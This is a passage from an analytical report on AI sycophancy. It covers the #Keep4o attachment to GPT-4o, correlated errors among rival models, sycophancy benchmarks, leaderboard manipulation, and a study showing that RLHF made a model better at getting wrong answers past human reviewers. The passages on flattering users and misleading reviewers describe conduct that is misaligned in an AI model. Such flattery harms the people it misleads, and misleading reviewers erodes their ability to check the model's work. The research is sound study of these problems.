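| Wider public values | 25.2% |
| Help with work or daily life, and shared history | 11.4% |

These percentages are rough because Wu has so far checked the labels for reasons on only 200 posts. The five models and one person who labelled those posts agreed moderately well. But the result fits Lai's. Practical help was the least common of the main reasons, and most posts that mentioned it also mentioned trust or emotional support. Only 2.3% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives, such as another company's model.

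None of these samples is representative of ChatGPT's users. People who were content with GPT-5, or who grumbled and moved on, had no reason to post under #Keep4o. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 28% of them. Wu's came from 6,270 accounts, which is less than 1% of Clubic's estimate of 800,000 people. We can learn from the studies why committed protesters objected, but not how many users were attached.

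The way OpenAI removed the model also seems to have mattered. In Lai's sample, 28% of the posts that complained about losing a choice also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 15% of the other posts. The share was 52% among posts that used words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these, too few to rely on. Complaints about lost choice had no clear link with expressions of grief.

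The evidence from February suggests that a gentler process may not reduce the resistance. Wu found more posts around that announced retirement than around the sudden one in August. But two weeks' notice is short, and users still had no way to keep the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI has since given longer notice for models that far fewer people mourned in public (30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*). Long notice is considerate when a model is merely old, but if the provider is retiring a model because it harms people, the harm continues throughout the notice period.

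### Why approval training might make a model harder to replace

Most switching costs don't depend on how bad the old model is. The property firm in the earlier example would have needed 400 hours to switch whether its old model misjudged a few leaks or nearly all of them, so a model that does enough harm becomes worth replacing.

Attachment may make users less willing to let a model go. If people rate agreement and reassurance highly, training on their approval produces a model that gives them more of both, even when it should correct them. Users then grow fond of the model because it takes their side, and they resist when the developer tries to make it less agreeable.

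Suppose each step of flattery does a user $100 of harm a year and raises the value she places on keeping the model by $150 a year. After one step, she would lose $50 by leaving, and after ten steps she would lose $500. She would stay however bad the model got, even if she knew about all the harm. If each step raised her attachment by only $50, and leaving also cost her a fixed $200, she would leave after more than four steps. So attachment has to grow about as fast as the harm for this argument to hold fully, and no study of GPT-4o measured either.

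Naito draws a similar conclusion for regulation. Once many people are attached to a model, changing it becomes politically or commercially difficult, so companies and governments have only a limited time to correct it easily. Companies may also keep old models running longer than they otherwise would. Naito's 150 posts show that people were upset in the first two days, but not that anyone found the model harder to correct. OpenAI's reversal a few days later, though, is what we would expect if the argument were right.

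### Was it the flattery they missed?

The argument fits GPT-4o only if the traits people missed were the ones that needed correcting. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it was launching a new product, not trying to reduce flattery, and it had already rolled back the especially sycophantic update from that April. Protesters praised GPT-4o's creativity and complained that GPT-5 was less reliable. A model can be creative or remember a long collaboration without praising bad ideas.

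The posts can't settle the matter, because people who enjoy flattery rarely describe it as flattery. Someone whose model agrees with everything she says is likely to write that it understands her, and so is someone whose model really does understand what she needs. Lai's theme of feeling validated and Wu's category for the style of answers would each include both users.

Complaints about OpenAI's changes to the model's behaviour are somewhat better evidence for the argument. In September 2025, when paying users had GPT-4o back, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Over the whole eight months, Wu found 5,746 posts objecting to such changes, including rerouting, new safety mechanisms and other restrictions, about a tenth of all the posts clear enough to classify. Wu does not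 break the figure down by month or by type of change, so it is unclear how many of these people still had GPT-4o or were objecting to a safety measure. But the posts do suggest that some protesters opposed changes to the model's behaviour as well as its removal. One Reddit user quoted by Mint complained that a later model, GPT-5.2, "constantly tries deescalating everything".

OpenAI wanted to reduce this attachment, among other things. According to Wu, when OpenAI described its safety work in August 2025, it listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance as an improvement of GPT-5 over GPT-4o. For users who relied on GPT-4o too heavily, the change that corrected the problem also took away the model they were attached to.

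Many protesters said that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, in which a user describes problems such as panic attacks, loneliness or thoughts of suicide. The researchers ran each conversation five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and a language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

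Average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, differences that chance could easily produce. The models differed more in how they handled danger. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognizing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In one conversation, in which a 17-year-old talks about self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognizing the crisis averaged 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

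Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misdiagnosed what had changed, but their test can't support that conclusion. Software alone rated the replies, and one of the researchers founded the company that makes it. All three models scored so close to the maximum for empathy that the scale may have been too coarse to separate them. The test measured six qualities, but not flattery, humour or creativity. It also used the API. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports that critics of the retirement had complained that the GPT-4o still available there was worse at conversation than the version they loved. The test compared GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5.2 that most people were using by the time of the retirement.

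If the scores are roughly right, they support both sides. The defender can say that a developer can remove the fault and keep the warmth people like, since GPT-5-mini missed fewer crises and seemed just as empathetic. The critic can reply that people campaigned to keep a model with a serious fault they couldn't see. A user in distress would find it hard to notice that a comforting answer has missed how much danger she is in.

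None of these four studies ran a direct test, which would let attached users talk to two models without knowing which was which. One would be GPT-4o, and the other would have the same warmth and humour but correct users' mistakes. If users were happy with the second model, attachment would not be a major obstacle to fixing flattery.

### Earlier companions

Users had grieved for an AI system before GPT-4o. In 2023 the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, cut back the app's romantic and erotic features. Lai cites a case study in which users described the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company. Replika's users had unusually strong ties to it. In a Harvard Business School study that Keeman and Keeman summarize, users reported being more satisfied with their Replika than with any human relationship except those with close family, and about 37% called it a partner.

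The Replika case is closer to the argument about approval than OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 is, because the app stayed, the companion kept its name, and the company changed a behaviour that many users valued but that it had come to see as a problem. Naito compares both episodes with the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and with new safety filters on the image generator Stable Diffusion. Naito judges that users of those systems had little attachment to them and complained mainly about cost, accuracy and creative limits.

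When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, Jaime Banks studied how its users responded. Those who saw their companion as a personality that could move tried to recreate it on a different service, while those who thought it belonged to that one app mourned it as dead. Many #Keep4o protesters took the second view. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote about a companion. For that user, another model would not be a replacement, however easily the software could connect to it.

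### What the protest achieved

The defender replies that the first protest only delayed GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, by 190 days. The second protest was larger, and a petition gathered more than 20,000 signatures, but OpenAI still retired the model. By then most users had moved to newer models, so the company had much less to lose. A provider can apparently withdraw an old model after giving people half a year to get used to a new one.

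Users may also have less time to grow attached to future models. GPT-4o was the default for well over a year, longer than any other model since the original ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 after the August protest and had retired it by March 11, 2026, so it lasted seven months at most. Studies of Replika users suggest that people usually grow attached gradually, though a few months may be long enough for some.

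Six months is still a long time to keep a harmful model in use. Clubic reported in February that OpenAI faced several wrongful-death lawsuits, and that in some, the person who died had talked at length with GPT-4o about plans for suicide. Courts have not yet decided whether the model was to blame. If it was, the people most at risk may have been among the least willing to give it up.

OpenAI says the protesters' feedback also "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendly style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. That is good product design if users missed only the warmth. But if some of them missed being agreed with, following their feedback may build the old model's fault into its replacement and reduce *q*, the share of the harm that a swap removes.

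The campaign has not ended. On October 7, 2026, a supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without its training data or methods. In Wu's sample, 976 posts had already asked for long-term preservation or for some way to run the model independently. If OpenAI agreed, nobody could withdraw GPT-4o, as is already true of DeepSeek's R1. Attached users who failed to keep the model in ChatGPT would then have made its survival permanent.

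### If attached users were a majority, or in charge

OpenAI could disappoint the people who still used GPT-4o in February without losing much revenue because there were few of them. Suppose a provider has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, retiring an old model would save it $1 million a month, and half of the users attached to that model would cancel. If 0.1% of subscribers are attached, the provider would lose 5,000 of them and $100,000 a month, so it retires the model. If 60% are attached, it would lose $60 million a month, so it keeps the model. The savings equal the lost revenue when 1% of subscribers are attached, so a small minority can be enough to make keeping a model worthwhile.

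Easy switching lets people leave a bad model, but it also makes this problem worse. Protesters threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and that threat is serious only if they can easily go elsewhere. When customers can leave in an afternoon, a provider that corrects a fault they like risks losing them to a rival whose model still has it.

The two rounds of protest suggest that the number of users affects whether a company backs down. OpenAI gave way within five days in August, when GPT-4o had been everyone's default until its removal, but held firm in February, when few people still used it. Other things had also changed by then, including the quality of the newer models, so two episodes at one company can't prove that the number of users made the difference.

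Whether a model is let go also depends on who decides. The people who retired GPT-4o don't seem to have been attached to it. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon," which offended protesters. At the Pentagon, by contrast, some staff liked Claude enough to stall when ordered to give it up, though Hegseth could overrule them.

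A minister or regulator who was attached to a model would be hard to overrule. Suppose a health minister has used one every day for two years to draft speeches and think through decisions, and a safety agency reports that it tells people what they want to hear. The minister has found it wise and helpful, so the report may seem exaggerated. If voters feel the same way about their own copies, the minister also has a political reason to ignore the report. A government could reduce the risk by letting people who don't use the model decide whether to replace it, much as a judge steps aside from a friend's case. But it would have to make this rule before most of the people who could be chosen to decide had become users.

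## Whether rival models have the same flaws

Users who switch from a flattering model gain little if the next one flatters them just as often. Researchers have measured how similar rival models are, but have studied factual errors far more than flattery.

### How many errors a replacement repeats

Suppose a model and its replacement each err on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, the replacement repeats only 10% of the first model's errors. If their errors correlate at 0.6, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means that the models always fail together, the replacement repeats 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 64% of them.

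As in the earlier shop example, a firm that swapped one model for the other would still have 100 errors. The overlap matters more to someone who asks the second model after the first has given a wrong answer, because the second is also wrong 64% of the time.

A more accurate replacement helps even when the errors correlate. If the old model errs at rate *a*, the new one at rate *b*, and the correlation is ρ, the new model repeats a share *b* + ρ√(*b*(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)/*a*) of the old errors. With *a* at 10%, *b* at 5% and ρ still at 0.6, that share is about 44%. For every 100 errors the firm had before, it would then have 50, of which about 44 would be old errors and 6 new ones.

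### How separately built models come to share a flaw

AI companies train their models on much of the same public web text, so a gap in that text can affect every model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically for simple classifiers. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to an unusual group, and several companies train on the same 1,000 randomly chosen examples. There is a 37% chance that the examples include nobody from the group, in which case every company's model may fail the same people. Retraining on the same examples wouldn't help, because they would still include nobody from the group. With 5,000 examples, the chance of missing the group falls below 1%. The proof shows that shared data can cause shared failures, but it doesn't measure how much of the similarity between commercial models comes from shared data.

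Models can also have a common ancestor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes two Llama models from Meta. One of them handles images as well as text and seems to be based on a text-only relative. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has announced a connection between the two.

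A third way models can come to share a flaw is by training on another model's answers, which developers often do because it costs less than paying people to write them. The "Sydney" character spread from Microsoft's chatbot to a Meta model, which suggests that traits can pass between models this way, but this is only one case, and newspaper articles helped spread the character.

Companies may also hire similar raters, give them similar instructions, or build their reward models on the same open-weight model. Any of these could lead two companies to reward the same mistakes. These are conjectures, and they are hard to test from outside because companies publish little about their raters or reward models.

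### Measurements of shared errors

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison, using two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and on one run by Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for models picking at random from the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

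These figures can't replace the 0.6 in the earlier example, because they measure how often the second model gives the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often it is wrong when the first one is. Two models could give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, even if such cases are very rare.

The study also found that models from the same company agreed more often than others, by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So a customer who switches from one leading model to another is choosing among the models that are most alike. These are associations, so they don't show whether shared data, shared methods or something else made the accurate models similar.

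Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and accurate models should agree in rejecting them, so the 20% includes correct rejections as well as shared errors.

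Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of how much models agree that adjusts for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance, since both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. The new measure builds on an older one, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the models agree on 91% of questions, the older measure gives (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The new one also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is.

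On their project's website, Goel and colleagues report that among more than 100 open-weight models, the more capable a model was, the more its mistakes resembled those of similarly capable models from other developers. This supports critics of the objection. If the trend continues, switching to a rival model will become less useful for avoiding shared errors, though better models will also make fewer errors. The similarity affects testing too, because models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

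Unlike those two studies, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked specifically at the few companies most customers choose between. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error on a question was its estimate minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

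| Pair of models | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 |

Some of the models may have learned the outcomes in training, but the average correlation between their errors, 0.77, hardly changed when Spiro removed the questions where this seemed likely. By the standard formula, averaging three forecasts with errors this correlated reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would (Spiro puts it at 1.3). For comparison, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

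Even perfect forecasters would show some of this correlation. If a question is a toss-up, two perfect forecasters both answer 50%, and whatever happens, both are off by half in the same direction. But chance can't explain all of the models' shared error, because the Metaculus community did much better. Its average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model, Claude. However, people on Metaculus could follow the news, while the models had only the question and a short description, so the models' shared errors may come more from missing information than from bias.

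The best evidence in Spiro's study for a common bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests shared training data, training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes, but tests none of them.

### The dispute over baselines

To call errors "correlated", researchers must compare them with the errors they would expect from independent models, and they disagree about what to expect. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that earlier studies did not account for the difficulty of the questions. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the leaderboard study.

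Suppose a test has 80 easy questions that no model misses and 20 hard ones that each model misses half the time, independently and at random. On average, each model gets 10% of the test wrong and two models both miss five questions. The second model therefore repeats half of the first one's errors, and the correlation between their errors is 0.44. This correlation arises only because the same questions are hard for both models.

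Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing. They estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then looked for agreement between models that these estimates couldn't explain. Most of the excess correlation shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. They also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement.

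Jo and colleagues don't conclude that the models are independent, because their method infers a question's difficulty from how many models miss it, so a blind spot that every model shares looks like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models by themselves, the excess correlation almost vanished, although these models are presumably closely related. It returned as they added other companies' models. They can't say whether the models on Helm share blind spots. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models fell into groups that seemed to reflect who had made them rather than which subjects they were good at, so the researchers conclude that some of the similarity among those models is real.

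This dispute matters less to a customer than to a researcher. In the example with 20 hard questions, the new model repeats half of the old one's errors whether the cause is the questions or the models' common origins. The cause matters if the customer wants a better model. If the questions are just hard, a more capable model may answer them correctly, but if every model was trained on the same faulty text, the customer needs one trained on different text.

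Difficulty also doesn't explain flattery well. If a model answers correctly and then changes its answer when the user objects, the question was not too hard for it.

### How far rival models differ in flattery

None of these studies measured sycophancy. The best-known comparison that did is *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025), which used the ELEPHANT benchmark to test eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. The benchmark tests for answers that protect users' self-image when they need correction or firm advice. In the paper's opening example, someone asks whether it was wrong to leave bags of rubbish hanging on a branch in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o calls the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

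Part of the benchmark consists of 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had also answered. On average, the models offered emotional reassurance in 76% of their answers, compared with 22% for people. They accepted the user's description of the problem in 90%, compared with 60%, and were indirect in 87%, compared with 20%. All eight models scored higher than people on every measure, which supports the critic's claim that a customer can't escape the flaw by switching companies.

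The other part uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Here the models differed widely. When the forum had blamed the poster, the most lenient model excused them 65% of the time and the strictest 18%. A customer who switched from the most lenient model to the strictest would avoid 72% of these misplaced excuses. But a model that condemned everybody would get a perfect score on this measure, so the strictest model's low rate may come from harshness as well as honesty.

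In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the Reddit part with newer models in spring 2026. They used 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed and 1,000 other conflicts, each told once from each side. They sent every prompt through both the API and the website that ordinary users visit. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for the API first, then for the website.

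| What the model did | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ChatGPT-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassured the person at fault | 74 / 89 | 82 / 93 | 96 / 96 | 89 / 90 |
| Softened its criticism or advice | 39 / 61 | 33 / 64 | 75 / 92 | 40 / 46 |
| Accepted the person's description of events | 63 / 59 | 45 / 60 | 63 / 93 | 62 / 63 |
| Told both sides that they were not at fault | 11 / 21 | 22 / 38 | 20 / 45 | 82 / 43 |

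Switching companies does little to reduce how often AI models reassure people who are at fault. On the websites, Claude reassured 93% of these people and ChatGPT reassured 96%. Even if the people reassured by each model overlapped as little as these rates allow, ChatGPT would still have reassured about 96% of those Claude reassured.

The models differed much more in how often they took both sides, telling each person in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong. A model that does this is agreeing with whoever is speaking. Through the API, DeepSeek did it in 82% of conflicts and Gemini in 11%, so switching from DeepSeek to Gemini would remove about 87% of these cases.

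The value of switching models therefore depends on which kind of flattery does the harm. Take the firm that loses $200,000 a year to bad advice and would pay $50,000 to switch, and assume that its losses fall in proportion to the flattery. If the losses come from telling both sides they are right, moving from ChatGPT to Gemini through the API removes 46% of them and saves about $91,000 a year. If they come from misplaced reassurance, the same move removes only 23% and saves about $45,000, which doesn't cover the cost of switching in the first year. The firm also has to choose the right rival, because through the API Claude told both sides they were right slightly more often than ChatGPT did, and DeepSeek did so four times as often as ChatGPT.

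The figures for taking both sides are the most reliable in the table, because each model had to give a verdict that a program could count. However, a model that blamed both people in every quarrel would score zero. GPT-4o judged the answers for the other three behaviours. Two people checked a sample of those answers, and where they agreed with each other, GPT-4o agreed with them only 64% to 73% of the time. GPT-4o marked 52% of these answers as accepting the person's description, while the checkers marked only 30%. Reassurance also isn't always a fault, because someone who has behaved badly may still need kindness. Defenders of the objection can fairly say that rival models differ most on taking both sides, the behaviour that is most clearly wrong.

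This good news applies more to businesses than to people using a chatbot at home. On the websites, the four models ranged only from 21% to 45% in how often they took both sides of a conflict, and three of them were between 38% and 45%. ChatGPT accepted the user's description of events in 93% of cases on its website, compared with 63% through the API. The instructions and other features that companies add to their websites may have made the answers warmer, but Klem and Peters couldn't tell which features were responsible. DeepSeek took both sides only about half as often on its website as through its API, so these additions can also reduce the flaw.

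Different tests also rank the same companies' models differently. Cheng and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash was among the least sycophantic models in their study. An earlier study by Fanous and colleagues, which challenged models' answers to factual questions, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic. A customer who chooses the model that does best on one test may get one that flatters in some other way.

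The rankings also go out of date quickly. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model while Klem and Peters were collecting answers. They also cite a study by Kirgis and colleagues that rated how strongly two of OpenAI's models praised users in long conversations. Through the API, the average rating fell from 1.98 for GPT-4o to 0.77 for GPT-5. So GPT-5, the replacement that many #Keep4o protesters resisted, seems to have flattered people less, at least through the API and in open praise.

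These comparisons give each model's overall rate, but not how often two models flatter the same person about the same thing. That overlap would show how useful a second model's opinion is. Klem and Peters have published all 57,000 of their models' answers, so other researchers could calculate the overlap.

### Whether approval is the common cause

If training on approval causes flattery, every company that trains this way has reason to expect the same flaw. There is good evidence that approval *rewards* flattery. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favour it on some questions, and Cheng and colleagues found that human preference datasets reward the behaviours their benchmark measures.

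*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examines whether approval training causes flattery. It covers three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Approval training comes after the models have learned from text and from example answers, and it uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The researchers gave every version three tests of sycophancy, which made nine comparisons in all.

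In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score before approval training was at least 92% of its score afterward. The training raised the score in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. It never raised SmolLM3's score.

The three models ended up very similar on one test and quite different on another. When users stated an opinion and asked which side the model took, all three agreed with them 71% or 72% of the time after learning from text alone, where a neutral model would agree half the time. By the end of training, they agreed 92% to 94% of the time. But when users objected to correct answers, the finished models' rates of giving in ranged from 43% for SmolLM3 to 68% for OLMo 3. Customers could therefore find a model that gives in less often and still get one that shares their politics. (The likeness is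 a little less surprising because the Allen Institute for AI made both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.)

Rewarding models for correct answers instead of approval may not remove the flaw, because learning to solve mathematical problems does not teach a model to disagree with users about politics. In OLMo 3's last stage of training, which rewarded answers that a program could check, the model's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points, more than in any other stage.

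The study doesn't rule out approval training as a cause, though. Yang and colleagues found that in all three models' training data, the answers marked as better leaned further towards sycophancy than the ones marked as worse, so this stage also pushed in that direction. The example answers had a larger effect, partly because the models saw 7 to 43 times as many of them. Many of those examples came from larger companies' models, which had already gone through approval training. The large models may have learned to flatter from that training, and the small ones may then have copied them.

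The two explanations lead to different advice for a customer who wants to escape the flattery. If it comes mostly from ordinary human text, a model never trained on people's approval could still flatter, so changing the training signal would not be enough. If it comes from copying another model's answers, a developer could avoid much of it by using example answers written by people willing to disagree. Someone could test this by training two copies of the same model, one on answers from a leading company's model and the other on answers written by people, and comparing how much they flatter before any approval training.

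## Whether buyers and users would notice the flaw and choose a better model

Some models on the market flatter people less than others, so a customer who wants to avoid flattery may be able to switch. But she will switch only if she can tell that the other model is better. Usually she knows how much she liked each model when she tried it, but not how much of the harm switching would remove.

Approval can therefore shape the models people use both when a developer trains on ratings and when someone picks a model. People stay with an assistant they enjoy. Developers give two versions to different groups of users and release the one that gets more thumbs-up clicks or return visits. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update after trial users seemed to like it. Buyers with no time for testing look at a public ranking, and the best-known one is based on votes. If people like flattery, all of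 these choices favour flattering models, even among models that nobody trained on approval.

### What people prefer when they try the models

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. People's behaviour in experiments shows this preference less clearly.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiments, which tested 11 models and then studied 2,405 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each talked to GPT-4o about a real quarrel from their past, after the researchers had told the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. People who got the version that agreed with them rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it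 8 to 9% more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make peace.

Many participants called the agreeing version "objective" or "fair". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint of the same paper that such descriptions were about equally common for both versions, so people don't seem to have noticed which kind they had. However, the other version told everybody they were wrong. Participants who had behaved reasonably had good grounds to dislike it, so the experiment can't separate a taste for flattery from a dislike of unfair blame.

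Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral version. They had 500 people talk briefly with an agreeing model, a neutral one and a challenging one, without labels, and asked which they would most like to go on talking to. The agreeing model won 54.6% of the choices, when a third would have been chance. People who chose it were more likely to explain that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model more often mentioned objective advice. In a separate three-week experiment by the same team, people didn't tire of the agreeing model. Their sense that it understood them grew. (Cheng and Lee worked on this paper too, so it isn't an independent check on theirs.)

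Naveed and Fain's own experiments are closer to an independent replication. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions, then tested them on factual questions, challenging each answer repeatedly. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most flattering one 8.7%. About 400 people then either discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its comments on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the version with no special instructions.

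Two details of this study help the defender. Flattery beyond the ordinary model's level earned no significantly higher ratings, so there may be a limit to how much users want, though with about 50 people per version in each study the researchers could have missed a small effect. The participants also never saw the questions on which the accurate version did better. Whether a four-day week should become standard has no established right answer, and the finished emails were about equally good whichever version had commented on them, so people put up with the disagreement without seeing any benefit from it. A buyer whose work has right answers might well rate the same model differently.

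### Whether people learn from a model's mistakes

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much that kind of feedback matters. Participants answered hard two-choice questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Only some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded participants on the fifth question.

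| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| People did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Four corrections were enough to make most people stop following a bad adviser. Without corrections, people followed the bad adviser at least as often as the good one, and the researchers treat the gap between 38% and 48% as no real difference. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with winning people over.

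A provider or regulator could try to supply the missing evidence with a warning. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel with a sycophantic model, and showed some of them a banner saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered trust and willingness to return. A person who saw it had only about a 54% chance of reporting less willingness to return than a person who didn't, where 50% would mean no effect. The banner had no reliable effect on how right people felt or whether they meant to apologize. So a warning may lead a few people to try another model, but it does little to reduce the model's influence on those who keep using it.

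Pointing out the flaw more specifically may work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that points out manipulative tactics in a model's answers. On a seven-point scale, people's intention to rely on the AI averaged 3.23 with the interface and 4.24 without it. Relative to the spread of answers, that difference is about three times as large as the banner's effect on willingness to return. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked different questions about different models. Someone also has to build such a tool and persuade people to use it.

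Some users notice the flaw without help. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' discussions of ChatGPT, found that some had noticed the chatbot's flattery and stopped trusting its judgement of their work. About 1.3% of the discussions mentioned this loss of trust. Others had noticed the flattery and welcomed the support.

### Rankings that count votes

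A buyer who distrusts her own impressions can consult other people's. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that simply counting wins would reward models that happened to face weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models, to find the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. On the chess-style scale for such ratings, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. If model A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win about 76% of votes against C, even if no visitor has compared the two.

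If voters even slightly prefer flattery, a flattering model could rank much higher on such a list. Suppose two equally useful models would otherwise split the vote evenly, but flattery shifts three of every hundred votes to one of them. That model gets 53% of the votes and leads by about 21 points, almost the whole gap between the four leading companies' best models in March 2026.

Singh and colleagues argued that some companies could prepare for the vote better than others, though they did not measure how far flattery sways voters. They examined two million votes on 243 models and found that a few large companies had tested many versions in private and published only the scores they liked. Meta tried 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. When the researchers raised the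 share of the site's data in a model's training examples from nothing to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena's operators replied that the paper contained several incorrect claims. Their *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that any bias from picking the best version "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. They promised to state openly that every provider may test several versions. If a provider had tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. According to The Decoder, they also stressed that they rank only the version a company releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed with their first response because he thought it skipped the main problem, that companies could submit dozens of versions and publish only the winner.

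The operators are right about luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each measured score is typically off by 10 points, the top scorer will look about 20 points better than it is, and new votes will correct that. But if the versions really differ in how warmly they agree with people, the company will pick the one that voters like most, and further votes will confirm the choice. A company may go further and customize a model to please voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the operators said that Meta's Llama 4 entry had been a customized model "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the version that the public could download.

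### When a wrong answer looks right

Votes and trials would still be useful if people reliably preferred correct answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that training a model on human approval, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made this less likely. A model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and reviewers had three minutes to judge it. After training, the model was hardly more accurate, but in one version of the experiment reviewers accepted 65% of its wrong answers, up from 41%. On programming tasks, the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

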